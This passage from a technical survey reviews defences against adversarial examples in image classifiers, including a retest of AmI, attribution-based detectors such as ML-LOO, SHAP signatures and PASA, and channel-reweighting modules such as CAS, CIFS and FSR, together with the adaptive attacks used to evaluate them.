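In the retest, AmI did not reproduce its published performance with the published setting. The retest doesn't establish Ma and Ye's further inference that Tao and colleagues obtained their high detection rates by adjusting $\beta$. When a single setting strongly affects the detection rate, a researcher can usually find a value that gives any desired result, so the match is weak evidence of how Tao and colleagues obtained their figures. The code they released might also differ from the version they used for their paper.

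A deployed detector also can't choose $\beta$ to suit an attack it hasn't yet identified. It could use a low value such as 8 for every input, which would strengthen the witnesses more and might detect all six attacks at least as often. But stronger changes also make disagreements more likely on ordinary photographs, and Ma and Ye give no false-positive rates for their tuned settings. They criticise the original test for including only adversarial examples, although Tao and colleagues reported false positives on two collections of ordinary photographs.

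Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results varied with the operating system and software framework. Tao and colleagues had released AmI for Caffe and later added a PyTorch version. AmI detected none of four successful attacks on Linux with Caffe, two of four on a Mac with PyTorch, and two of three on Windows with PyTorch. The Windows count is doubtful because the two networks gave different answers for one of the attacks that Ma and Ye record as missed, and AmI is supposed to flag such disagreements.

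These samples are too small to compare detection rates, and Ma and Ye don't say whether every system received the same altered images. The samples do show that the networks' predictions varied between settings. For one person, the original network predicted the same wrong identity on all three systems, while the steered network's prediction was different on each. Ma and Ye suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch copies of VGG-Face differ in accuracy and may classify even the same image differently. If so, part of the variation comes from the network under attack rather than AmI.

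### Whether a smaller β restores detection

The most favourable claim in the retest is that AmI can detect Carlini's attack if $\beta$ is 5 instead of 60. Ma (2023) had made a similar claim in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, but withdrew the paper nine days after posting it. The 2025 retest bases its claim on three images that fooled both networks in the same way at $\beta = 60$. At $\beta = 5$, the steered network's wrong answer for each image differed from the original network's, so AmI flagged all three.

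Ma and Ye generated 6,705 images using Carlini's attack code and sorted the results by which network identified the person correctly. The table uses their labels.

| Original network | Steered network | Label | $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | True negative | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | False positive | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | True positive | 4 | 0 |
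| Wrong | Same wrong answer | False negative | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | True positive | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At $\beta = 5$, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the original network had classified correctly. At $\beta = 60$, it flagged only 10 of 4,251 such images. A detector that flagged images at random at a rate of 92% would have about a 78% chance of catching all three examples behind the claim.

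The steered network seems to stop working at the lower setting, $\beta = 5$. It identified the right person in only 437 of the 6,705 images (6.5%), compared with 80% for the original network, and was never right when the original was wrong. AmI was supposed to leave a network that could still recognise a face from its eyes, nose and mouth. Most of the disagreements at this setting probably come from damage to the steered network, which would make it disagree with the original on almost any image.

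The 92% was measured on images produced by an attack, not on untouched photographs, so it is not a false-positive rate in the usual sense. Each image may contain changes too weak to fool the original network but strong enough to affect the steered one. However, the steered network at $\beta = 60$ agreed with the original on nearly all such images, which suggests that the changes alone don't cause the disagreement. Ma and Ye do not report running AmI at $\beta = 5$ on ordinary photographs, which would give the true false-positive rate.

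The original network's error rate also differs sharply between the two columns, with 13 of 4,264 images wrong in one and 1,320 of 6,705 in the other. That network doesn't use $\beta$, so the setting can't affect whether an image fools it. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, the 2,441 additional images must include 1,307 of the successful attacks. Ma and Ye say that 4,264 attacks "were carried out successfully" at $\beta = 60$, but don't explain what happened to the rest, or why so few of the 4,264 fooled even the undefended network.

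Carlini's attack also runs until both networks give the same wrong answer, so images made for one detector setting are not a valid test of another. A fair test of $\beta = 5$ would repeat the whole search against the retuned detector and include an adaptive attack on both networks at once.

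## Detecting attacks from the pattern of attributions

AmI changes the activations in a copy of the network, whereas other detectors leave the network unchanged and compute attributions for each incoming input. These detectors are based on the assumption that the network relies on different features when it is wrong than when it is right, so an adversarial example should have unusual attributions even if it looks normal. Some detectors mask the features with the highest attribution scores and check whether the answer changes. Others pass the scores, or statistics computed from them, to a second model that classifies the input as adversarial or not.

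### Masking the pixels with the highest attributions

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses the masking approach with pixels as the features. The method computes Integrated Gradients for the predicted class, using a black image as the baseline. It then blacks out a growing share of the pixels with positive scores, starting from the highest, and flags the input if the network's prediction changes early.

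A small linear example shows when this works. Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from six regions of a picture and labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The detector masks the region that contributes most to "cat". A clean picture of a dog has contributions of −2, −2, −2, −1, −1 and 0. An attacker can add a patch worth 10 points to the last region, or noise that adds the same amount to every region. The classifier labels all five pictures in the table "cat".

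| Picture | Contributions to "cat" | Total | Total after masking | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, −1 | 8 | 6 | No |
| Unclear cat | 3, 1, −1, −1, −1, 0 | 1 | −2 | Yes, wrongly |
| Dog with a patch | −2, −2, −2, −1, −1, 10 | 2 | −8 | Yes |
| Dog with faint noise | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| Dog with stronger noise | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 | No, wrongly |

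Masking a region flips the answer when that region's contribution is larger than the total. This can happen because the region dominates, as with the patch, or because the total is small. Unclear photographs also have small totals, and an attacker can avoid a small total by adding more noise, so a small total is not a sign of an attack.

Jha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used the FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks, as well as DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. The table shows how often masking changed the network's answer, which for unaltered images is the false-positive rate.

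| Images | Share masked | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top 20% | 19% | 72% | 68% | 67% | 53% |
| ImageNet | Top 0.4% | 33% | 71–76% | 71% | 95% | 97% |

The model's answer changed much more often for adversarial examples, but a detector that rejects a third of ordinary photographs is hard to use. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels lowered the false-positive rate on ImageNet to 18%. The method detected visible patches best. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the answer for 98% to 99.7% of the images on which a banana, toaster or baseball patch had fooled the model. Smaller patches were easier to detect because they concentrated the attribution in fewer pixels.

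Jha and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples in general depend on a few pixels with high attributions. The patch results support this, but the results for other attacks may have a simpler explanation. As in the tests of AmI, when an attack seeks the smallest change, masking may flip the resulting image's label because the image lies just across the decision boundary. Two such attacks, DeepFool and C&W, had the highest detection rates on ImageNet, though not on MNIST. Masking randomly chosen pixels would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

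Each input requires one Integrated Gradients calculation and one further evaluation of the network per masking level. Jha and colleagues test only the full mask at each level because they assume that masking more pixels with positive scores can only weaken the prediction. This is true of linear models but not of deep networks in general.

### Measuring the spread of attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler attribution method, called leave-one-out. It sets one pixel value at a time to zero and records how far the probability $f_c$ of the predicted class falls:

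$$\phi_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value $i$ removed. The detector summarises all the scores by their interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. On CIFAR-10, most adversarial images had a larger IQR than natural ones.

This finding fits poorly with the idea that the attack depends on a few pixels. If only a few pixels mattered, the middle half of the scores would be close to zero and the IQR would be small. Low confidence could explain a larger IQR. If removing a pixel lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by 0.1, the probability falls by about $0.1\,p(1-p)$, which is 0.001 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.024 at $p = 0.6$. The scores for the less confident prediction would therefore be about 24 times as spread out, even if the network used the pixels in the same way.

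Yang and colleagues found that the IQR at the output failed against adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence. Their full method, ML-LOO (multi-layer leave-one-out), therefore also measures how removing each pixel value affects neurons in the middle layers. A logistic regression combines the spreads for these neurons into one decision. It needs adversarial examples for training, and Yang and colleagues used 1,000 of them along with their originals.

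The tests of ML-LOO used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The table gives detection rates for one CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to flag 5% of natural images. JSMA is an attack that changes few pixels, and Boundary Attack uses only the network's decisions.

| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on C&W |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 98% | 98% |
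| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
| PGD | 98% | 48% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

The detector transferred well to attacks that make small or sparse changes but poorly to PGD and FGSM. Its performance also depended on the confidence of the attack. After training on C&W examples of mixed confidence, it detected 94% of high-confidence ones but only 21% of low-confidence ones, again with 5% false positives. These rates were still better than those of the three comparison detectors. A stricter threshold could also reduce detection. At 1% false positives, ML-LOO detected 86% of C&W examples on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, but only 33% on two of the other networks.

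The method is slow because it evaluates the network once for every value in the image. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 evaluations, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels needs 150,528. The scores for middle layers come from the same evaluations. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling the pixels to reduce the number of evaluations.

### Training a detector on Shapley values

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, attributed a classifier's decisions to neurons in its penultimate layer. They expected decisions on adversarial examples to depend more on non-robust features, as defined by Ilyas and colleagues, which should show up as an unusual mix of important neurons. In one example, an image of a car that PGD had altered so that the classifier labelled it "cat" produced an attribution pattern with parts typical of each class.

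For each input, a version of SHAP for deep networks scores how much each neuron in this layer contributes to each class. Fidel and colleagues call the list of scores a signature. Their CIFAR-10 network has 64 neurons in this layer and ten classes, so each signature has 640 scores. They trained a small neural network to distinguish the signatures of normal and adversarial images, using about 10,000 adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and 26,500 for MNIST. These examples came from several white-box and black-box attacks.

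Fidel and colleagues report performance mainly as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial example a higher score than a random normal input. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, and the detector caught most types of attack at a high rate with 5% false positives. When they left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, the AUC was 0.965 and 0.973. However, they defined a type as a combination of attack and distance measure, so the training data could still contain the same attack with a different distance measure.

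The test doesn't show that the Shapley values contributed anything beyond the activations, because Fidel and colleagues did not compare their detector with one trained directly on the activations. Only one linear layer separates these neurons from the class scores, so a neuron's Shapley value for a class score is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average on reference data. If SHAP explains the class scores, the 640 numbers are therefore rescaled copies of 64 activations. If it explains the final probabilities instead, the values follow a more complicated formula but still depend only on those activations.

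They also don't report the time per input, but explaining a single layer should take far less computation than running leave-one-out on every pixel. A later project, *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, computes neuron contributions layer by layer and replaces the scores with a bitmap marking the critical neurons.

### Whether an attacker must fool two systems

Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker now has to compromise the classifier and its explanation at the same time, and that existing attacks can't do both. But the attacks they tested were not designed to affect the explanation, so the results are little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attack that was.

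The argument depends on the two goals conflicting, so that few small changes can achieve both. It also depends on the explanation being a second obstacle, but the detector computes the explanation from the same network and input. An attacker who knows the network can compute the attribution too, and can often add it to the attack's loss function. Carlini and Wagner used a similar method to evade earlier detectors. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) describes ADV², an attack that misleads a classifier while keeping the explanation map close to the original.

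The attacker also does not have to reproduce the original explanation. Natural images have varied attributions, so a detector must accept a range of them. In the masking example, the dog with stronger noise passes because its total is high, even though its contributions look nothing like the clean dog's. An attack may even evade a detector without being designed to. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a defence with a different kind of detector, which caught only 20% of attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attacks had targeted only the classifier.

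Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and said they are not trivial because computing SHAP values is not differentiable. This gives their detector little protection, because an attacker could aim for the penultimate-layer activations of a genuine image from another class. Matching those activations exactly would produce the same signature as that image.

Yang and colleagues did let the attacker optimise for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. They added a penalty to the C&W attack for exceeding the detector's threshold and increased its weight until the detector no longer flagged the image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with 5% false positives.

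| Detector | Fools the classifier | Evades the detector | Does both | Average Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | – | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation at the output layer | 93% | 100% | 93% | 0.43 |
| ML-LOO with standard deviation | 52% | 100% | 52% | 1.23 |
| ML-LOO with IQR | 58% | 78% | 36% | 1.07 |

The single-layer detector offered almost no protection. The multi-layer version forced the attacker to make larger changes. Yang and colleagues stress that the attack on the IQR version failed for 64% of images.

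That failure rate probably overstates the protection. The stated attack objective penalises large changes but doesn't cap them, so an attacker could replace the image with a natural photograph of something else, which this detector would accept about 95% of the time. A success rate of 36% therefore suggests that the optimisation was weak. Because the IQR is not differentiable, the attack targeted the standard deviation instead, which may explain why this version looked safer.

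Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, ran a similar test on a detector that adds random noise to the input and measures two changes:

$$\delta_1 = \|Z(x') - Z(x)\|_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \|\mathrm{IG}(x') - \mathrm{IG}(x)\|_1,$$

where $x'$ is the noisy copy, $Z$ the list of class scores and $\mathrm{IG}$ the Integrated Gradients. PASA sets its thresholds for both from natural images. On MNIST, noise affected adversarial images more than natural ones, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it affected them less. Adversarial examples are therefore not always the more fragile inputs.

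On a CIFAR-10 network, PASA's AUC against PGD was 0.98. It fell to 0.75 when the attacker also matched the original image's attributions, 0.76 when the attacker matched its class scores, and 0.69 when the attacker did both. All these attacks still fooled the classifier every time. The combined attack took about 28 seconds per image instead of 0.065, which is slow but practical for an attacker with a few images to alter.

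Even 0.69 may be too favourable to PASA. PASA measures how much the scores and attributions change under noise, whereas the attack was designed to reproduce their original values. Matching the original class scores also pulls the classifier back towards the right answer. An attack that directly optimised $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ might do better.

Bhusal and colleagues also tested whether attributions helped the detector. On CIFAR-10, attributions alone did almost as well as the full detector for one network, but worse than class scores alone for another. On ImageNet, combining attributions and class scores was clearly better than using either alone. For a single-layer network, they show that $\delta_2$ is roughly proportional to the change in the output, so the two measures overlap.

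They also retested ML-LOO's statistic, using the IQR of Integrated Gradients without the middle layers or any training on attacks. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST, 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 networks, and below 0.5 on ImageNet. This suggests that the IQR alone works poorly outside simple images, although the test was not a replication of ML-LOO. The IQR method took 0.054 seconds per image, compared with 0.016 for PASA and 0.005 for a noise-based detector without attributions.

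### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from images to network security. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, studied a neural network that recognises malicious traffic from internet-connected devices. They computed SHAP values for its input features, then used the values for unaltered malicious traffic to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new set of values badly, the detector flags the traffic as adversarial. Training requires no adversarial examples.

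The detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 clean samples. Out of 10,000 adversarial samples per attack, it missed 52 for FGSM, none for PGD and 96 for DeepFool. Some attributions changed drastically under attack, such as the time between packets, which rose from 33rd to 2nd in importance under FGSM. However, the published table lists the same SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool for many features, which two different attacks are unlikely to produce.

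Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the traffic classifier, but none of their attacks tries to evade the autoencoder. The attacks also change the measured features directly. In discussing their own test on network traffic, Bhusal and colleagues caution that such changes may be impossible to produce with real traffic. Sharma and colleagues call their method fast but give no time per input.

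*Extending XReason* (Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar, 2025) replaced approximate attributions with formal explanations. XReason explains boosted decision trees by translating them into logic and using a solver to find a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. The extended tool, XReason+, also supports LightGBM, a popular type of boosted trees, and collects the important features of each class with their typical ranges.

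To check an input, the tool counts the features in its explanation that are not normally important for the predicted class or that lie outside the typical range. It then divides this count by the number of features in the explanation to get the score. For example, if two of five features are counted, the score is 0.4.

On a dataset of network attacks, the tool's own adversarial examples changed the model's prediction for 2,821 of 8,853 test samples, and the detector identified 1,731 of them (61%). Jemaa and colleagues don't report the running time or the false-positive rate. Without the false-positive rate, the 61% means little, because a detector that flagged 61% of all inputs at random would catch just as many attacks.

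The logic guarantees that the explanation is true of the model even when the model is wrong, so an adversarial example also has a correct formal explanation. An attacker who knows the target class's typical ranges could keep the important features within them, which would bring the score to zero. Jemaa and colleagues did not test such an attack.

Attributions also need to be compared with simpler signals. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports high detection accuracy from 51 statistics computed from the image alone, such as measures of its frequencies, edges and texture. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses graphs of a network's internal representations, and its final evaluation includes attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. The SHAP fingerprints and XReason+ were not tested against such attacks.

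*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test, for ensembles in which each vote uses only a random subset of the features. An attacker who alters at most $T$ features can change only the votes that include one of them, so altered features that change the final answer must have influenced many votes. The paper uses this to derive a minimum number of altered features that must appear among the $e$ highest attributions, even if the attacker tries to preserve the explanation. The guarantee can't be used to tell whether an attack has taken place, because a clean input also has $e$ highest attributions, and it doesn't help against noise that changes every pixel slightly.

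## Reweighting channels inside image classifiers

Detectors reject an adversarial example but leave the classifier as vulnerable as before. A more ambitious approach is to change the activations inside the network so that it classifies the altered image correctly. Since 2021, researchers have built modules that do this. Each module sits between two layers of an image network, estimates which activations support the right answer, and adjusts the activations for each input. Most modules score whole channels, although some score single activations or image positions. Researchers almost always combine the modules with adversarial training, so the relevant baseline is the same training without the module.

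### How an attack changes the channels

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, studied the last layer before the output in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the 512 channels over all image positions and counted a channel as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest average. In ordinary networks, PGD examples produced stronger and more evenly spread activations than natural images did. The attack also activated many of the channels that natural images of a given class rarely activate.

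Adversarial training largely removed the difference in activation strength between natural and adversarial examples. But when Bai and colleagues sorted the channels by how often natural images activated them, adversarial examples still activated many of those ranked between about 350 and 500.

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorted channels by their weight for the true class, because a rarely used channel isn't necessarily harmful. The network's final layer is linear, so activating a channel with a negative weight lowers that class's score. In an adversarially trained network, about 150 channels near the bottom of this ranking were much more active on adversarial examples than on natural images. The network's accuracy under PGD was 69.0% for cars and 16.7% for cats. For cars, the most active channels generally had the largest weights, but for cats they didn't.

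Adversarial attacks disrupt a network's processing before the last layer. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces AEVis, a tool for finding where the disruption begins. For each image, the tool searches for a datapath, which is the smallest set of neurons that can maintain the network's prediction, together with their connections. In one case, an attack made the network classify a panda as a monkey. The altered panda image's datapath diverged from that of a normal panda image at one layer and merged with that of a normal monkey image at a later layer.

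Cao and colleagues then measured how much neurons in earlier layers contributed to those at the divergence and the merger. They traced the error to one channel that no longer detected the outline of the panda's ear and to the network detecting a monkey's face that wasn't there.

The smallest set of neurons isn't unique, because several neurons can play similar roles. Cao and colleagues therefore favoured datapaths in which the normal and altered images share channels, so some of the overlap between the datapaths comes from the method. Their case study covers two pairs of images, which is enough to show how a diversion can happen but not how attacks usually work.

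### Suppressing channels that contribute little

Bai and colleagues' module, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), works in three steps:

1. It averages each channel $f_j$ over its positions.
2. It passes the averages to a small linear classifier, which has a weight $M_{j,c}$ for each channel $j$ and class $c$.
3. It multiplies each channel by its weight for one class and sends the result to the next layer:

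$$\tilde f_j = \begin{cases} M_{j,y}\, f_j & \text{in training, where } y \text{ is the true class,}\\ M_{j,\hat y}\, f_j & \text{at test time, where } \hat y \text{ is the small classifier's prediction.}\end{cases}$$

The network and the small classifier learn together from adversarial examples. With $S$ modules in the network, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{final}} + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} L_s ,$$

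where $L_s$ is the error of the small classifier in module $s$ and $\beta$ sets its importance.

Because the small classifier is linear, CAS replaces each channel's average with that channel's contribution to one class score. Channels that contribute little shrink towards zero, and those with a negative weight change sign.

### Selecting channels by relevance

Yan and colleagues objected that CAS had not been shown to suppress the channels that cause the problem. Their own module, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), uses gradients to decide which channels to turn down:

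1. A small probe network makes a first prediction from the current layer, with a score $p_i$ for each class.
2. The module takes the classes with the $k$ highest scores and measures how their total changes if a small amount $\delta_j$ is added everywhere in channel $j$:

$$g_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_j}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_i .$$

3. It turns this relevance into a multiplier $m_j$ that is never negative, and multiplies the channel by it.

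During training, the second step uses the true class instead of the top prediction. The method uses the probe in place of the rest of the network because using the real layers would require higher-order derivatives, which could make training unstable.

Yan and colleagues tried three formulas for the multiplier. The table shows the accuracy with each under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The same network without the module reached 46.64%.

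| Formula | Multiplier | Effect | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{-10 g_j})$ | Almost switches off channels with negative relevance | 49.87% |
| Softplus | $\tfrac{1}{5}\log(1+e^{5 g_j})$ | Also strengthens channels in line with their relevance | 50.38% |
| Softmax | $e^{g_j}/\sum_i e^{g_i}$ | Concentrates activity in a few channels | 51.23% |

The main tests use the softmax version with $k = 2$, which raises the time for one pass through the training data only from 166 to 172 seconds. Because $g_j$ is a gradient, CIFS ranks channels by sensitivity rather than contribution, so an inactive channel can still get a high multiplier.

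### When the first prediction is wrong

Both modules use a first prediction to choose channels, and an attack may already have made that prediction wrong. For example, suppose a layer has four channels and the same weights produce both the first prediction and the final answer.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "cat" | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Weight for "dog" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
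| Weight for "ship" | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Activation, clean cat | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation, attacked cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The clean picture scores 8 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −3 for "ship". The attack weakens channel 1 and activates two inactive channels, which changes the scores to 3, 5 and 1, so the first prediction becomes "dog".

CAS multiplies the activations by the "dog" weights, so (2, 2, 1, 1) becomes (0, 2, 2, 1). This deletes channel 1, the best evidence for a cat. CIFS with $k = 1$ also uses only the "dog" weights, so the relevances are (0, 1, 2, 1), and the sigmoid formula gives multipliers of about (0.5, 1, 1, 1). With $k = 2$, CIFS adds the "cat" and "dog" weights to get (2, 2, 2, −2), and the multipliers become about (1, 1, 1, 0).

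| Reweighting of the attacked picture | New activations | "Cat" | "Dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 5 | Dog |
| CAS, predicted class | 0, 2, 2, 1 | −1 | 7 | Dog |
| CAS, true class (training only) | 4, 2, 0, −3 | 19 | −1 | Cat |
| CIFS, $k = 1$ | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | Dog |
| CIFS, $k = 2$ | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 4 | Cat |

CAS increases the wrong class's lead from 2 points to 8. CIFS with $k = 2$ corrects the answer by removing channel 4, which mainly indicates a ship. CIFS would not have helped if the attack had worked only through channel 3, because that channel supports one of the top two classes.

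Bai and colleagues use the predicted class because the true one isn't available at test time. Yan and colleagues use the top two classes instead, since the true class is often ranked second. Under PGD, an adversarially trained network ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images, in the top two for 71.71% and in the top three for 81.60%. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also share useful channels.

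Their tests support this reply. With $k = 1$, accuracy was 47.24% whether the attacker targeted only the probes or also the final answer, so fooling the probes was enough. With $k = 2$, an attack on only the probes left their accuracy at 48.72% and the final accuracy at 54.96%, so the later layers corrected about 6% of the images. An attack that also targeted the final answer reduced the final accuracy to 51.23%. Using three classes lowered this to 49.91%, presumably because a third class adds irrelevant channels.

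Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 87.63% to 83.86%. The selection can still favour the wrong channels for the 28% of attacked images whose true class is not in the top two.

### Recalibrating activations instead of removing them

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argued that both modules throw away useful evidence. They appealed to the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that non-robust features can predict the correct label. Their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), works on single activations, so it can treat two positions in the same channel differently:

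1. A small network gives every activation a robustness score $r$, which the module turns into a mask $m$ between 0 and 1.
2. The mask splits the activations $f$ into a robust part $f^+ = m f$ and a non-robust part $f^- = (1-m) f$.
3. A second network $R$ computes a correction for the non-robust part: $\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\,R(f^-)$.
4. The next layer receives the sum $\tilde f = f^+ + \tilde f^-$.

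All products are element by element. During training, the mask includes random noise. At test time the noise terms are equal and cancel, and the published formula reduces to

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1 .$$

A score of 0.2 gives a mask value of 0.88, and a score of −0.2 gives 0.12. Kim and colleagues chose a smooth mask because a hard cut-off could cause gradient masking.

The module is trained with two extra losses, which use an auxiliary classifier. The first trains the classifier to predict the true class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part. The second trains it to predict the true class from the non-robust part after the correction. FSR needs these labels only for training, so at test time it doesn't depend on an initial class prediction.

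Since $f^+$ and $f^-$ add up to $f$, the four steps simplify to

$$\tilde f = f + (1-m)\,R(f^-) .$$

FSR adds a learned correction to the activations, mostly where the robustness score is low. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the correction network ends in a ReLU, so the correction can raise activations but not directly lower them. "Reweighting" is therefore a loose description of the method. Some of the benefit could also come from the additional layers rather than from separating robust and non-robust features.

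Other papers apply the same idea. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) recalibrates the high-frequency part of the activations instead of filtering it out. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recalibrates features in models that combine several views of the same object, adding the corrected adversarial features back to the clean ones. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) still multiplies activations by a factor, but gives each activation its own, on the grounds that one factor per channel is too coarse.

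### Guided dropout and attention

Dropout normally switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing*, used contributions to choose the neurons instead. In the layer before the class scores, they computed

$$R = \mathrm{mean}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}\,A\right| ,$$

where $A$ is a neuron's activation and $L$ the loss. At each training step they kept the neurons with scores at or above the median and switched off the rest.

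This seems to contradict their aim, because they had found that more robust networks have fewer high-contribution features. Wu and colleagues suggest that training these features on their own lets the usual penalty on large weights shrink them. They also changed the training loss, so the method's overall performance doesn't show how much the dropout contributes.

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, weighted image positions instead of channels. A small network compares the features $l_n$ at each position $n$ with a summary $g$ of the whole image and produces a score $c_n$. The classifier then uses the weighted sum

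$$h = \sum_n w_n l_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{e^{c_n}}{\sum_m e^{c_m}} .$$

They also tested a penalty that keeps the features of clean and attacked images close together. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two networks.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | C&W, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.79% | 38.64% | 39.98% |
| With attention | 82.75% | 40.36% | 40.31% |
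| With the penalty | 79.52% | 43.70% | 42.87% |
| With both | 81.21% | 44.02% | 42.75% |

Attention improved clean accuracy by about two points, but the penalty produced most of the robustness. Adding attention to the penalty raised accuracy by 0.32 points under PGD and lowered it by 0.12 under C&W. The summary $g$ is computed from the attacked image, so the attack can influence the attention weights.

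### How much of the gain survives stronger attacks

CAS looked robust mainly because the attacks targeted the wrong part of the network. Yan and colleagues attacked it with the loss

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,L_{\mathrm{final}} + \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} L_s$$

and let the attacker choose $\beta$. A value of 0 targets only the final answer, while larger values give more weight to the predictions inside the modules. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

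| Attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, final answer only | 83.17% | 88.45% | 88.24% |
| CAS, both targets ($\beta = 2$) | 56.06% | 49.76% | 50.62% |
| CAS, first module only | 55.99% | 45.29% | 43.22% |
| Same training without CAS | 55.11% | 46.62% | 44.72% |

When the attack targeted only the final answer, CAS's accuracy under PGD was higher than its clean accuracy of 86.73%, and PGD was less effective than one-step FGSM. Both are signs of gradient masking. This probably happens because CAS chooses a class to set its weights, and the gradient doesn't capture the effect of switching to another set. When the attack targeted the first module directly, CAS was less robust than the unmodified network. Changing the target mattered much less for CIFS, whose accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 52.64% to 51.23%.

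The main CIFS results have a different problem, because they compare networks at the end of training, when adversarially trained networks have often become less robust by overfitting to the adversarial examples they have seen. Yan and colleagues also report the best accuracy reached during training. The accuracies in the table are measured against PGD with 100 steps.

| Network | Training | Best | At the end |
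|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Without CIFS | 49.47% | 44.72% |
| ResNet-18 | With CIFS | 49.76% | 48.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Without CIFS | 54.17% | 47.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | With CIFS | 52.03% | 51.51% |

At the end of training, CIFS was about four points ahead on both networks. At the best point in training, it was level on the smaller network and two points behind on the larger one. Its main benefit was therefore to limit overfitting, which stopping earlier could also do. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered accuracy under this attack from 48.83% to 43.65%.

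In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retested the modules using each module's official code and recommended settings. They also tested their own module, A3, and FTA2C, a 2026 refinement of FSR that aligns the features of clean and adversarial examples more closely. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Brackets show the change in percentage points from the same adversarial training without a module.

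| Module | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% (+0.90) | 43.40% (−0.88) |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% (+2.18) | 43.65% (−0.63) |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% (+2.33) | 45.92% (+1.64) |
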